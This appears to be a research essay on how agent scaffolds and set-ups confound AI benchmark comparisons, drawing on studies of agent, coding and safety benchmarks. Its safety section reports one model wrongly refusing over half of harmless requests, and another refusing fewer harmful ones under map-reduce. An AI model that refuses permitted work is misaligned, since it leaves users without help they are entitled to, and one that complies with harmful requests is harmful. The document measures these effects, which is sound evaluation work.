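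The choice of statistical method makes less difference to the conclusion. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the variances in four other ways, and with these the difference between benchmark scores has 5% to 28% more scaffold variance than a single score. Three of the four methods use plain successes and failures instead of log-odds, which is closer to subtracting percentages, so switching to percentages doesn't make the scaffold effect cancel.

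More seriously, the 13 scaffolds may be the wrong ones for this purpose. For each benchmark, the leaderboard usually includes a general-purpose scaffold and one or two specialist scaffolds written for that benchmark. A tester who subtracts one benchmark score from another has to use a scaffold that can run both benchmarks. General-purpose scaffolds may affect different benchmarks more evenly than specialist ones do, in which case subtraction would work better than these figures suggest. Testing this would require running several general-purpose scaffolds on all nine benchmarks.

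### The reliability of difference scores

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they subtract one test score from another, for example to compare scores before and after a course of therapy. They define a test's reliability as the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the people who took it, rather than from error. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two tests correlate more strongly, the difference between their scores generally becomes less reliable.

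In a hypothetical example, two tests each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, so 0.9 of the variance is true and 0.1 is error. Their scores correlate at 0.8. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025) gives the variance of a difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. This rule applies separately to the true scores and the errors.

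If the errors are independent, the whole covariance of 0.8 comes from the true scores. The difference then has a true variance of 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.6 = 0.2 and an error variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Two very good tests have produced a difference with a reliability of only 0.5. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, writes the same calculation as a formula for tests with equal variances:

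reliability of the difference = (ρ₁₁ + ρ₂₂ − 2ρ₁₂) / (2 − 2ρ₁₂)

Here ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ are the reliabilities of the tests and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for AI benchmarks. Epoch AI found median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 in two groups of benchmark pairs, one with pairs from the same category and one with pairs from different categories. If each benchmark had a reliability of 0.9, the differences between their scores would have reliabilities of about 0.69 and 0.52.

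Differences can be reliable, as Mohiyeddini acknowledges. If the two tests in the example correlated at only 0.4, the reliability of the difference would be 0.83. Differences become unreliable when the tests measure nearly the same thing, because most of the true variance cancels while the errors remain.

#### When the errors are shared

The formula assumes that the two tests have independent errors. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* points out that this is a separate assumption and doesn't follow from the definition of a true score. Running two benchmarks in the same scaffold violates the assumption because the scaffold affects both scores.

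Errors shared by two tests make the difference between their scores more reliable. In the earlier example, the tests had reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8. If half of the error variance is common to both tests, 0.05 of the 0.8 covariance comes from error and 0.75 from true scores. The true variance of the difference then rises to 0.3, its error variance falls to 0.1, and its reliability is 0.75. If the tests shared all of their error, the reliability would be 1.

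About half of the scaffold variance in the agent benchmarks is shared too, and yet the subtraction makes things worse. The reason is that the benchmarks share even more of the capability. Using the estimates from Hardy and colleagues, the true variance of a single score is M plus BM, or 0.88, of which 0.61 is shared. The true scores on two benchmarks therefore correlate at 0.69, while the scaffold errors correlate at 0.49. The rule for differences gives

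- a true variance of 0.88 + 0.88 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.54
- an error variance of 1.53 + 1.53 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.56

These are the same figures as before, so the reliability again falls from 0.36 for one score to 0.26 for the difference.

When both tests have the same variance and the same reliability, the difference between their scores is more reliable than a single score only if the errors correlate more strongly than the true scores. Subtracting benchmark scores therefore improves reliability only if the scaffold's effects on the two scores are more strongly correlated than the capabilities that the benchmarks measure.

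#### Repeating the test does not expose the error

If a tester checks a difference by running both benchmarks again in the same scaffold, BA and BMA will be the same the second time. They make the difference look stable without making it informative about the model. Rocha and colleagues describe the same problem in measurements of brain and body activity, where errors that persist between sessions can be mistaken for a lasting trait of the person.

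Error bars that cover only the choice of tasks have the same weakness. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues studied the change between two tests taken by 1,517 students taught in 89 groups across 32 school districts. When they compared districts but left the groups or the students out of the analysis, they underestimated the error and overestimated the reliability. Leaving out the scaffold would have a similar effect on a comparison of benchmarks. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which they cite, require testers to report the reliability of a difference whenever they interpret or act on it.

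Low reliability can also have a less troubling cause, which is that the true differences barely vary. Rocha and colleagues note that if everyone changes by the same amount, even a perfect measurement of the change has no true variance to detect. Similarly, if all models had the same strengths and weaknesses, the difference between a model's scores on two benchmarks would have a reliability of zero. The scores might still be accurate, but their difference would not distinguish one model from another.

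### Comparing two models on two benchmarks

Comparing two models in the same scaffold removes more of the scaffold's effect. On a single benchmark, B, A and BA cancel in the difference between the models' log-odds, and I and IA also cancel if both models try the same tasks. The difference in general capability, M, remains. MA and BMA also remain, since a scaffold may suit one model better than the other.

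A double difference subtracts the gap between two models on one benchmark from their gap on another. Suppose model X leads model Y by 1.2 in log-odds on GAIA and by 0.3 on SciCode. The double difference is 0.9, which suggests that X is relatively better at the kind of work in GAIA. It would also be 0.9 if X led by 3.2 on GAIA and 2.3 on SciCode, or if X trailed by 0.3 on GAIA and 1.2 on SciCode, so it can't show which model is more capable overall.

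The second subtraction removes M and MA and leaves only BM and BMA. The table shows the variances for the four kinds of comparison, again leaving out task sampling and differences in benchmark difficulty.

| Comparison | General capability | Benchmark-specific capability | Scaffold effects | Share due to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model on one benchmark | 0.61 | 0.27 | 1.53 | 36% |
| One model, difference between two benchmarks | 0 | 0.54 | 1.56 | 26% |
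| Two models on one benchmark, same scaffold | 1.22 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 67% |
| Double difference, same scaffold | 0 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 47% |

The gap between two models on one benchmark is the best of the four measures for a tester who wants to know which model is more capable. If the tester wants to know what a model is relatively good at, only benchmark-specific capability matters. It makes up 11% of the variance in a single score, 21% in the gap between two models, 26% in the difference between two benchmarks and 47% in the double difference. Subtraction helps with this narrower question, partly because general capability is now a source of unwanted variance.

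Even with a share of 47%, a double difference is not very reliable. Its scaffold effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so scaffold effects alone could easily produce a value of 0.9. Averaging over three scaffolds would raise the share to about 73%. Using a different scaffold for each model, as companies often do when they test their own models in their own tools, would lower the share to 26%, because BA would no longer cancel.

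Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows what kind of specialization might remain once general capability is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation between models. The first combination, which Epoch AI interprets as general capability, gives the benchmarks positive weights and explains about half of the variance.

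The second is much smaller. Models score high on it if they do well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

"Claudiness" is plausible as a measure of specialization, since Anthropic has concentrated on agents that write code. But it was only borderline distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. The data also include scores from different scaffolds. If developers had built better agents around Claude than around its competitors, some of the "Claudiness" would be due to elicitation.

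### Averaging instead of subtracting

For ranking models, averaging the scores of two benchmarks is better than subtracting one from the other. Averaging keeps general capability and shrinks the effects specific to each benchmark, while subtracting removes general capability and adds those specific effects together.

A single benchmark often ranks models poorly even when it does well at ranking systems, meaning particular models in particular scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of each of the nine benchmarks for models and for systems. An advantage that depends on the scaffold counts as error in the reliability for models, but as a real difference in the reliability for systems. The table also gives the model reliability that each benchmark would reach with an unlimited number of similar tasks.

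| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
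| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Most of these rankings are reliable enough for choosing an agent to use, but often not for deciding which model is better. The low figure for GAIA is consistent with Starace's finding that the scaffold's effect there differs between models. The figures for the two coding benchmarks near the middle of the table mean that the scaffold's effect could also differ considerably between models on those benchmarks.

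Adding more tasks would barely help. The largest possible improvement is about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline, and the figure for Online-Mind2Web would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks reduce the effect of which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, but not the effect of a scaffold suiting one model better than another.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well one scaffold's ranking of models agrees with another's on the same tasks. Agreement ranges from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58, so agreement there may be low, but the estimate is imprecise. In a separate test of τ-bench with the four scaffolds that come with it, Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold altered the ranking of models, and that it moved one model's score by up to 27 percentage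 points.

The reliabilities are low partly because reliability depends on how much the models differ, and leading models are often close together. The same benchmark might rank a more varied group quite well. A reliable ranking also does not imply reliable scores. When Hardy and colleagues asked whether the scores themselves would stay similar with other tasks and scaffolds, the reliabilities were lower on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several.

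Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark that distinguishes models best, hurt the pooled ranking more than removing any other.

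The general capability, M, that Hardy and colleagues extract also seems to predict how models rank on other tests. They compared the ranking of models by M with rankings on four outside benchmarks, leaving out any of the nine that overlapped. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of the benchmark scores. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four showed a statistically conclusive advantage over the simple average.

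Pooling benchmarks can't remove an advantage that a scaffold gives one model on every benchmark. With the variances estimated above, nine benchmarks in one scaffold would reach a reliability of at most 0.76, however many tasks they had. Even an unlimited number of benchmarks would reach only 0.82. Running the nine benchmarks in three scaffolds would raise their limit from 0.76 to 0.88.

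## Coding leaderboards: two models in the same scaffold

The most informative comparison in the nine-benchmark data was between two models on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Some coding leaderboards allow a closer look at this comparison because they publish the result of every task for more than a hundred agents.

In the shift form, with one extra term, the log-odds that an agent solves a task are

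log-odds = θ + δ + u − d

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the scaffold's effect on every model, and d is the task's difficulty. The extra term u, the pair term, is how much better or worse this model does in this scaffold than θ and δ predict. For two models on the same task in the same scaffold, subtraction leaves

(θ₁ − θ₂) + (u₁ − u₂)

As in the nine-benchmark data, the scaffold's general effect and the task's difficulty cancel, but the pair terms don't. Their difference, u₁ − u₂, is the mismatch in this comparison.

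### One gap in six scaffolds

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) ran three small coding models in six scaffolds on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of the models, Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-4.7-Flash.

| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder | GLM-4.7 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63% | 42% | 21 | 0.85 |
| Agentless | 39% | 23% | 16 | 0.76 |
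| OpenCode | 61% | 51% | 10 | 0.41 |
| mini-swe-agent | 57% | 49% | 8 | 0.32 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19% | 28% | −9 | −0.51 |
| SWE-agent | 22% | 51% | −29 | −1.31 |

Without a pair term, the last column would be roughly constant. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, since each score is based on 100 tasks, but not the swing from 21 points ahead in OpenHands to 29 behind in SWE-agent. A tester who used only one of these scaffolds could have concluded that either model was better, depending on the scaffold.

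The set-up may explain some of this. Zhao and colleagues changed some time and budget limits during the experiment to keep runs manageable, and the limits weren't equivalent across scaffolds. They also note that Qwen3-Coder-Next has published scores of 70.6% to 71.3% in three scaffolds. A model's score may depend much less on the scaffold when each scaffold is carefully configured for that model.

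### How large the pair term is

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated all the terms of the equation from public results for 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and most agents tried each one five times. The method assumes that capabilities, scaffold effects and pair terms each follow a bell curve, and it estimates the width of each curve.

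Many models on these leaderboards appear in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core, dropping runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. The table gives the variance components in log-odds, with their shares of the total.

| Data | Models | Scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
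| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 111 | 65 | 1.66 (53%) | 1.19 (38%) | 0.29 (9%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, core | 10 | 10 | 5.11 (81%) | 0.85 (14%) | 0.31 (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 55 | 45 | 2.40 (88%) | 0.22 (8%) | 0.10 (4%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core | 26 | 18 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Comparisons between two models reflect capability better when both run in the same scaffold. In the SWE-bench core, capability makes up 81% of the variance when the models run in different, randomly chosen scaffolds, and 94% when they share a scaffold, which removes the scaffold component. With all the Terminal-Bench runs, capability's share rises from 88% to 96%.

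The shares are this high partly because the models differ so much. The SWE-bench runs go back to October 2023, when models were far weaker. Someone choosing between two current models faces a much smaller gap, but the pair terms don't shrink with it. With the core's variance of 0.31, the difference u₁ − u₂ has a standard deviation of 0.79. If one model is truly better by 0.5 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 62%, the weaker model would still lead in about 26% of scaffolds on SWE-bench and about 13% on Terminal-Bench. If the true difference is 1.5, the weaker model would lead in only 3% of scaffolds even on SWE-bench.

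The three small models that Zhao and colleagues tested are an extreme case. A standard analysis of variance on the log-odds of their 18 scores gives variances of about 0.01 for the model, 0.21 for the scaffold and 0.29 for the model-scaffold pair, which includes chance variation. The pair variance is about as large as Bulut's, but the model variance is much smaller. This comparison is rough because Bulut analyzes individual tasks rather than total scores.

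Shares from different studies can therefore differ without contradicting each other. Hardy and colleagues found that models and scaffolds varied about equally, while Dan and colleagues attribute 2.7% of the variation in task outcomes to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the scaffold explained 2.9% and the model 0.8%.

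#### The test of strict additivity

If capability and scaffold effects simply add, every pair term is zero. Bulut tested this by dropping the pair term and measuring how much worse the equation fitted. The test statistic was 185 in the SWE-bench core and 181 in the Terminal-Bench core, far above the threshold of about 4 for significance at the 5% level, so strict additivity is clearly false.

This does not prove that some models suit some scaffolds, because Bulut's pair term is specific to a run. It therefore includes the effect of anything that differs between runs with the same labels, such as a newer version of the scaffold, more attempts, or luck. These differences are large. When Bulut predicted 24 runs from earlier runs of the same pair, the 95% intervals contained the actual ability only 58% of the time. The true interaction is probably smaller than the estimates, but nobody can tell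 how much smaller until leaderboards record versions and budgets.

The pair term also includes recording errors. Two SWE-bench runs had task files that contradicted their reported scores. In one, Gemini 3 Pro's reported score was 69.6%, but the file marked every task as failed. Including these two runs among 168 would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

### Why the full leaderboard gives scaffolds 38%

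On the full SWE-bench leaderboard, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Suppose a company submits one agent whose model and scaffold nobody else has used, and it scores very well. That score can't show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. Bulut's method has to divide the credit in proportion to the estimated variances, so a little over half goes to the model and 38% to the scaffold. For most runs, the split depends more on the assumed normal distributions than on any evidence about that run.

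The model labels make this worse. Thirty-four runs don't disclose their model, and Bulut treats each as using a different one. Another 23 use several models, and Bulut counts them all as using one "ensemble" model, so real differences between their models can look like differences between scaffolds. When only the 109 runs that disclose a single model are included, the scaffold share falls to 24%.

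The core's 14% is more trustworthy, but the scaffold share drops mainly because the model variance triples, from 1.66 to 5.11. The scaffold variance falls only from 1.19 to 0.85, so the lower share doesn't mean that scaffolds have less than half the effect they seemed to have. If the core's models had varied only as much as those in the full data, the scaffold share would have been 30%. The 14% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, because the core has only ten models and ten scaffolds. The better-connected Terminal-Bench data give a narrower interval for all runs, from 4% to 14%.

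### Two readings of the same leaderboard

Two earlier analyses of SWE-bench Verified seem to contradict each other. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability, with no term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together, and finds that this works well. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on the scaffold (a range of 29.8 percentage points), and that the better of two scaffolds for one model can be the worse for another.

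The 30-point range is consistent with additivity, because a scaffold that helped every model equally could produce it. That effect would cancel when two models run in the same scaffold. The reversed orderings are evidence against additivity, because if each score were the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's, the scaffolds would rank in the same order for every model.

Ge and colleagues tested their additive equation by predicting results for pairs of model and scaffold that were missing from the data used to fit it. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation scored 0.930, compared with 0.949 for a standard statistical model fitted to all the results and 0.852 for a baseline that used only how often agents solved each task.

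That is good prediction but a weak test of additivity. In a related test, Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, and then with the smaller. The AUC was 0.937 both times, against 0.939 for the sum. Since such different rules do almost equally well, we can't learn much from the AUC about how the two abilities combine. A high AUC comes mostly from knowing which tasks are hard. There were also few scaffolds per model, which makes a sum easy to fit, and 46 of the 72 scaffolds in their combined data appeared only once.

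Liu and colleagues tested the interactions directly. They looked for cases where two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, and asked whether the difference between the scaffolds was the same for both models. In six of nine cases it was not, after correction for the number of tests. (They also report that an additive fit explains 98.9% of the variation among 20 scores, but that fit has 16 adjustable numbers, so it would look good almost regardless.)

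One of the reversals involves Agentless and a scaffold from the software company EPAM. With GPT-4o, EPAM's agent was 12 or 13 points behind Agentless, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was two or three points ahead, a change of 15.1 points. Claude still led GPT-4o in both scaffolds, by about 27 points in EPAM's agent and about 12 in Agentless, so the gap between the models also changed by 15.1 points. Reversals of models seem to be less common. Bulut found 15 comparisons in which two models had run in the same two scaffolds, and the better model changed in only two of them, both with small gaps.

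Some of the apparent fit between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and EPAM's agent may just be EPAM improving its agent between submissions. EPAM submitted this pair three times, solving 198, 277 and 314 tasks, and Liu and colleagues use the average. If they had used only the lowest result, the interaction would have shrunk from 75.5 tasks to 10.5. But five of the nine interactions remain significant with the best submission for every pair, so they can't all be dismissed.

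Both analyses can be right, because each run covers 500 tasks, which is enough to detect pair terms too small to affect an AUC much. A sum is good enough for predicting which tasks an agent will solve, but it may not be for deciding which of two similar models is better. Ge and colleagues themselves warn that additivity may fail as companies train more models alongside specialized scaffolds.

### Percentages or log-odds

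Bulut's predictions also provide some evidence on which scale to use. Bulut hid some runs and predicted each one's score from other runs that used the same model or the same scaffold. For the SWE-bench runs in the table, the model and scaffold never appeared together in the remaining data. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified (36 runs) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (102 runs) |
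|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| Model and scaffold effects added in percentages | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Model and scaffold effects added in log-odds | 7.4 | 4.1 |

The comparison that makes log-odds look far better than percentages is unfair to percentages. The percentage rule adds the model's average score to the scaffold's average and subtracts the overall average. Suppose the overall average is 50%, and a scaffold has no effect but has only run strong models, which average 70%. For another model that averages 70%, the rule predicts 90%, because it counts the strength of the models twice. Bulut's log-odds method avoids most of this error by estimating the model and scaffold effects together. A percentage rule fitted in the same way might have done much better.

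Another of Bulut's results supports the same conclusion. For 83 runs where only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the percentage rule was off by 9.6 points and the log-odds method by 11.2. The percentage rule did better with less information, as one would expect if double counting were its main problem.

Log-odds still have two advantages, since they can't predict a score above 100% and they allow for the smaller gains available near the ceiling. But the difference between 13.7 and 7.4 doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the scale. On SWE-bench, the average of the model's other runs was slightly more accurate than the log-odds method, so knowing the scaffold didn't help.

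### A fixed reference scaffold

A leaderboard can make same-scaffold comparisons by running every new model in one public scaffold. SWE-bench has mini-swe-agent for this, and Terminal-Bench has Terminus 2.

Bulut checked how well such a scaffold represents the others by removing all the Terminus 2 runs, estimating each model's capability from the remaining scaffolds, and comparing the result with the model's ability in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across 25 models. This figure is more convincing than the 0.974 that Ge and colleagues had found, because their estimates included the Terminus 2 runs, which on average made up about a third of the evidence on each model.

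A correlation of 0.95 means a reference scaffold reliably separates strong models from weak ones, but it leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained. Given the spread of capability on Terminal-Bench, that is an error of roughly 0.5 in log-odds for a typical model, some of it due to imprecise estimates. Among models whose capabilities were only a third as spread out, the same errors would reduce the correlation to about 0.7.

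Zhao and colleagues report that in mini-swe-agent, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 49% of the tasks and a third model, Devstral-Small, solved 22%. In OpenHands, Devstral-Small solved 54% and GLM-4.7-Flash 42%, so an OpenHands user who relied on the mini-swe-agent results would have chosen the model that did worse there. Devstral-Small's advantage in OpenHands is not surprising, because its developers had worked with the makers of OpenHands.

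The reference scaffold, here mini-swe-agent, can also make every model look better than it will be elsewhere. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared four models in mini-swe-agent with the same models in Codex, OpenHands and Pi, on 58 chains of coding tasks. The models did clearly better in mini-swe-agent in five of the 12 comparisons and clearly worse in none. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke tests it was supposed to keep passing in 26% of chains in mini-swe-agent and in 36% to 62% in the other three scaffolds.

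Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, write that comparing models is valid when the scaffold is fixed. This is right as a claim about that scaffold. They advise users to choose a model and a scaffold together, and Bulut and Liu and colleagues likewise recommend testing a model in the scaffold it will run in. A tester who wants a more general answer can average the gap between the models over several scaffolds. Averaging over three would reduce the standard deviation from the pair terms in the SWE-bench core from 0.79 to 0.45.

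#### Whether rankings are safer than scores

It would help if rankings carried over between scaffolds even when scores did not. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports a similar-sounding result for a method that predicts agents' ranks and scores. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, its rank predictions stayed accurate for agents in a scaffold it had not seen (a rank correlation of 0.92), while its score predictions got worse (the share of variance explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65).

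The experiment tested whether a subset of tasks could stand in for a whole benchmark. Each agent from the new scaffold had already run the subset, and the method predicted that agent's full score from those results, so any general effect of the scaffold was in both the subset results and the full score. The result supports running fewer tasks, but it doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes.

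It is also unclear whether scaffolds caused the fall in score accuracy. The share of variance explained was even lower, at 0.54, when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents instead of a whole scaffold.

### A gap that tripled, and a rerun

The τ-bench test by Zhang and colleagues shows how easily chance variation can be mistaken for an interaction between model and scaffold. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on 15 online-shopping requests in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. These are the results for the two Claude models.

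| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.067 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.200 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.067 |

The gap between the two models' scores is the same in three of the scaffolds, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the scaffold's effect. Between tool calling and ReAct, for example, both scores fall by 20 points. In the few-shot scaffold, which adds worked examples to the prompt, the gap triples.

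With 15 tasks, however, a gap of 0.067 is one task and a gap of 0.200 is three. Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool calling, without changing anything, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, which is two more tasks. If they had got that result first, the gap with tool calling would have been 0.200, the same as with the few-shot scaffold.

The few-shot results may have another flaw. Other researchers had found that the examples supplied with this scaffold overlapped with the test questions in τ-bench's airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the retail tasks, where nobody had reported an overlap, but they still advise caution about the few-shot gap.

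They present the results as rough estimates, and none of their tests comparing each model's best and worst scaffolds found a significant difference. If all the results were independent, a tester would need about 200 tasks in each scaffold for a 13-point change in the gap to reach two standard errors. Using the same tasks for both models and both scaffolds would probably reduce that number, but 15 tasks is far too few.

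## Safety benchmarks: when answer format changes the factor

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which chance matters much less. Gringras ran six models in four set-ups on four safety benchmarks. He analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers he collected, after removing faulty records such as those from the wrong version of a model. Safety benchmarks measure how a model tends to behave more than what it can do, but a set-up can distort both kinds of score, and ratios and differences work the same way for both.

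Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ uses questions about short passages to test whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions describe a user's opinions and test whether the model picks the answer that the user would like. The fourth, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, is open-ended. It has 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse, and another language model grades the replies.

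In the direct set-up, the model gets the question in a single call. ReAct adds a loop with three simple tools. In the critic set-up, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, falsehood and other faults, and the first copy may then revise it. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls and combines the results. The table gives the average score in the direct set-up and how many percentage points each of the other set-ups differs from it. The sycophancy row leaves out Gemini 3 Pro.

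| Benchmark | Format | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple choice | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | Multiple choice | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Open-ended | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

### What a ratio would report

Adding these changes to the direct scores gives the map-reduce scores. The ratio of the TruthfulQA score to the score on XSTest and OR-Bench is 1.12 in the direct set-up and 0.79 in map-reduce. A tester who relied on this ratio would conclude from the direct scores that the models are better at truthfulness than at deciding when to refuse, and would conclude the opposite from the map-reduce scores.

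Map-reduce lowers one score and raises the other, so the gap between them changes on any scale where a higher score gets a higher value. In log-odds, the gap goes from 0.55 to −0.88.

Two benchmarks with the same format don't necessarily share a factor either. The ratio of BBQ to TruthfulQA scores is 1.09 in the direct set-up, 1.08 in ReAct, 0.95 with the critic and 1.29 in map-reduce. The critic probably lowers BBQ scores because its instructions are to look for bias, which makes the model less likely to name anyone. With the critic, BBQ accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage gave the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't and the right choice was to say so. In a follow-up with a fixed number of calls, strong instructions to check for bias lowered the BBQ scores of all six models by 2 to 22 points, while strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised all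 six TruthfulQA scores by up to 19 points.

Gringras reports that the interaction between set-up and benchmark explains 3.2 times as much of the variation in results as the set-up's average effect. If a set-up's effects on four benchmarks were unrelated, the average effect would account for about a quarter of their variance and the interaction for three-quarters, a ratio of 3. The reported ratio therefore gives no sign of a shared effect that subtraction could cancel. In the nine agent benchmarks, by contrast, about half of the scaffold variance was shared. Gringras's result depends heavily on map-reduce, however, because there were only four set-ups.

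### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Take a BBQ question with three options: Robert, Margaret and "not answerable". The passage doesn't say who did the thing in question, so the right choice is "not answerable". Map-reduce handles the question in three steps:

1. The model reads the passage, the question and the options, and writes sub-questions.
2. Separate calls answer the sub-questions. Each sees only its own sub-question, which usually doesn't include the options. Nothing reminds the model that it may decline to name anyone, so it may answer "Robert".
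3. A final call sees the original question and options along with the answers from step 2, and has to choose a letter. If those answers point to Robert, it may well choose Robert.

Gringras traced 150 runs through map-reduce. The answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 first-step prompts, but in only 8 of the 423 second-step prompts.

An open-ended request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, has no answer options that could be lost when the model splits it up. The model can answer the parts and join them into a reply that the grader can still judge. But map-reduce can affect such a test in other ways. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of harmless requests in the direct set-up and 37.1% in map-reduce, while Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Since three-quarters of the requests are harmless, a set-up that makes models more willing to answer can raise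 the score even if it also makes them less safe.

Other faults affected open-ended tests more. One was a configuration error that limited answers to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) in every set-up. In the Gemini 3 Pro runs for which Gringras had logs, the model's final call reached at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of open-ended answers but only 1.6% of multiple-choice ones, though reaching the limit doesn't always change the grade.

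To test whether the lost options explained the lower scores, Gringras added them to every prompt in the second step, with a note telling the model to consider them. He ran this version on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
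| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all five models, the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The estimates for individual models are imprecise (the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%), and some of the recovery may come from the note. Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to cause the loss. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points on a similar set of questions.

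### The same questions in two formats

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The last column shows the open-ended score divided by the multiple-choice score.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | 1.58 |
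| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | 1.07 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | 1.05 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | 0.99 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | 0.89 |

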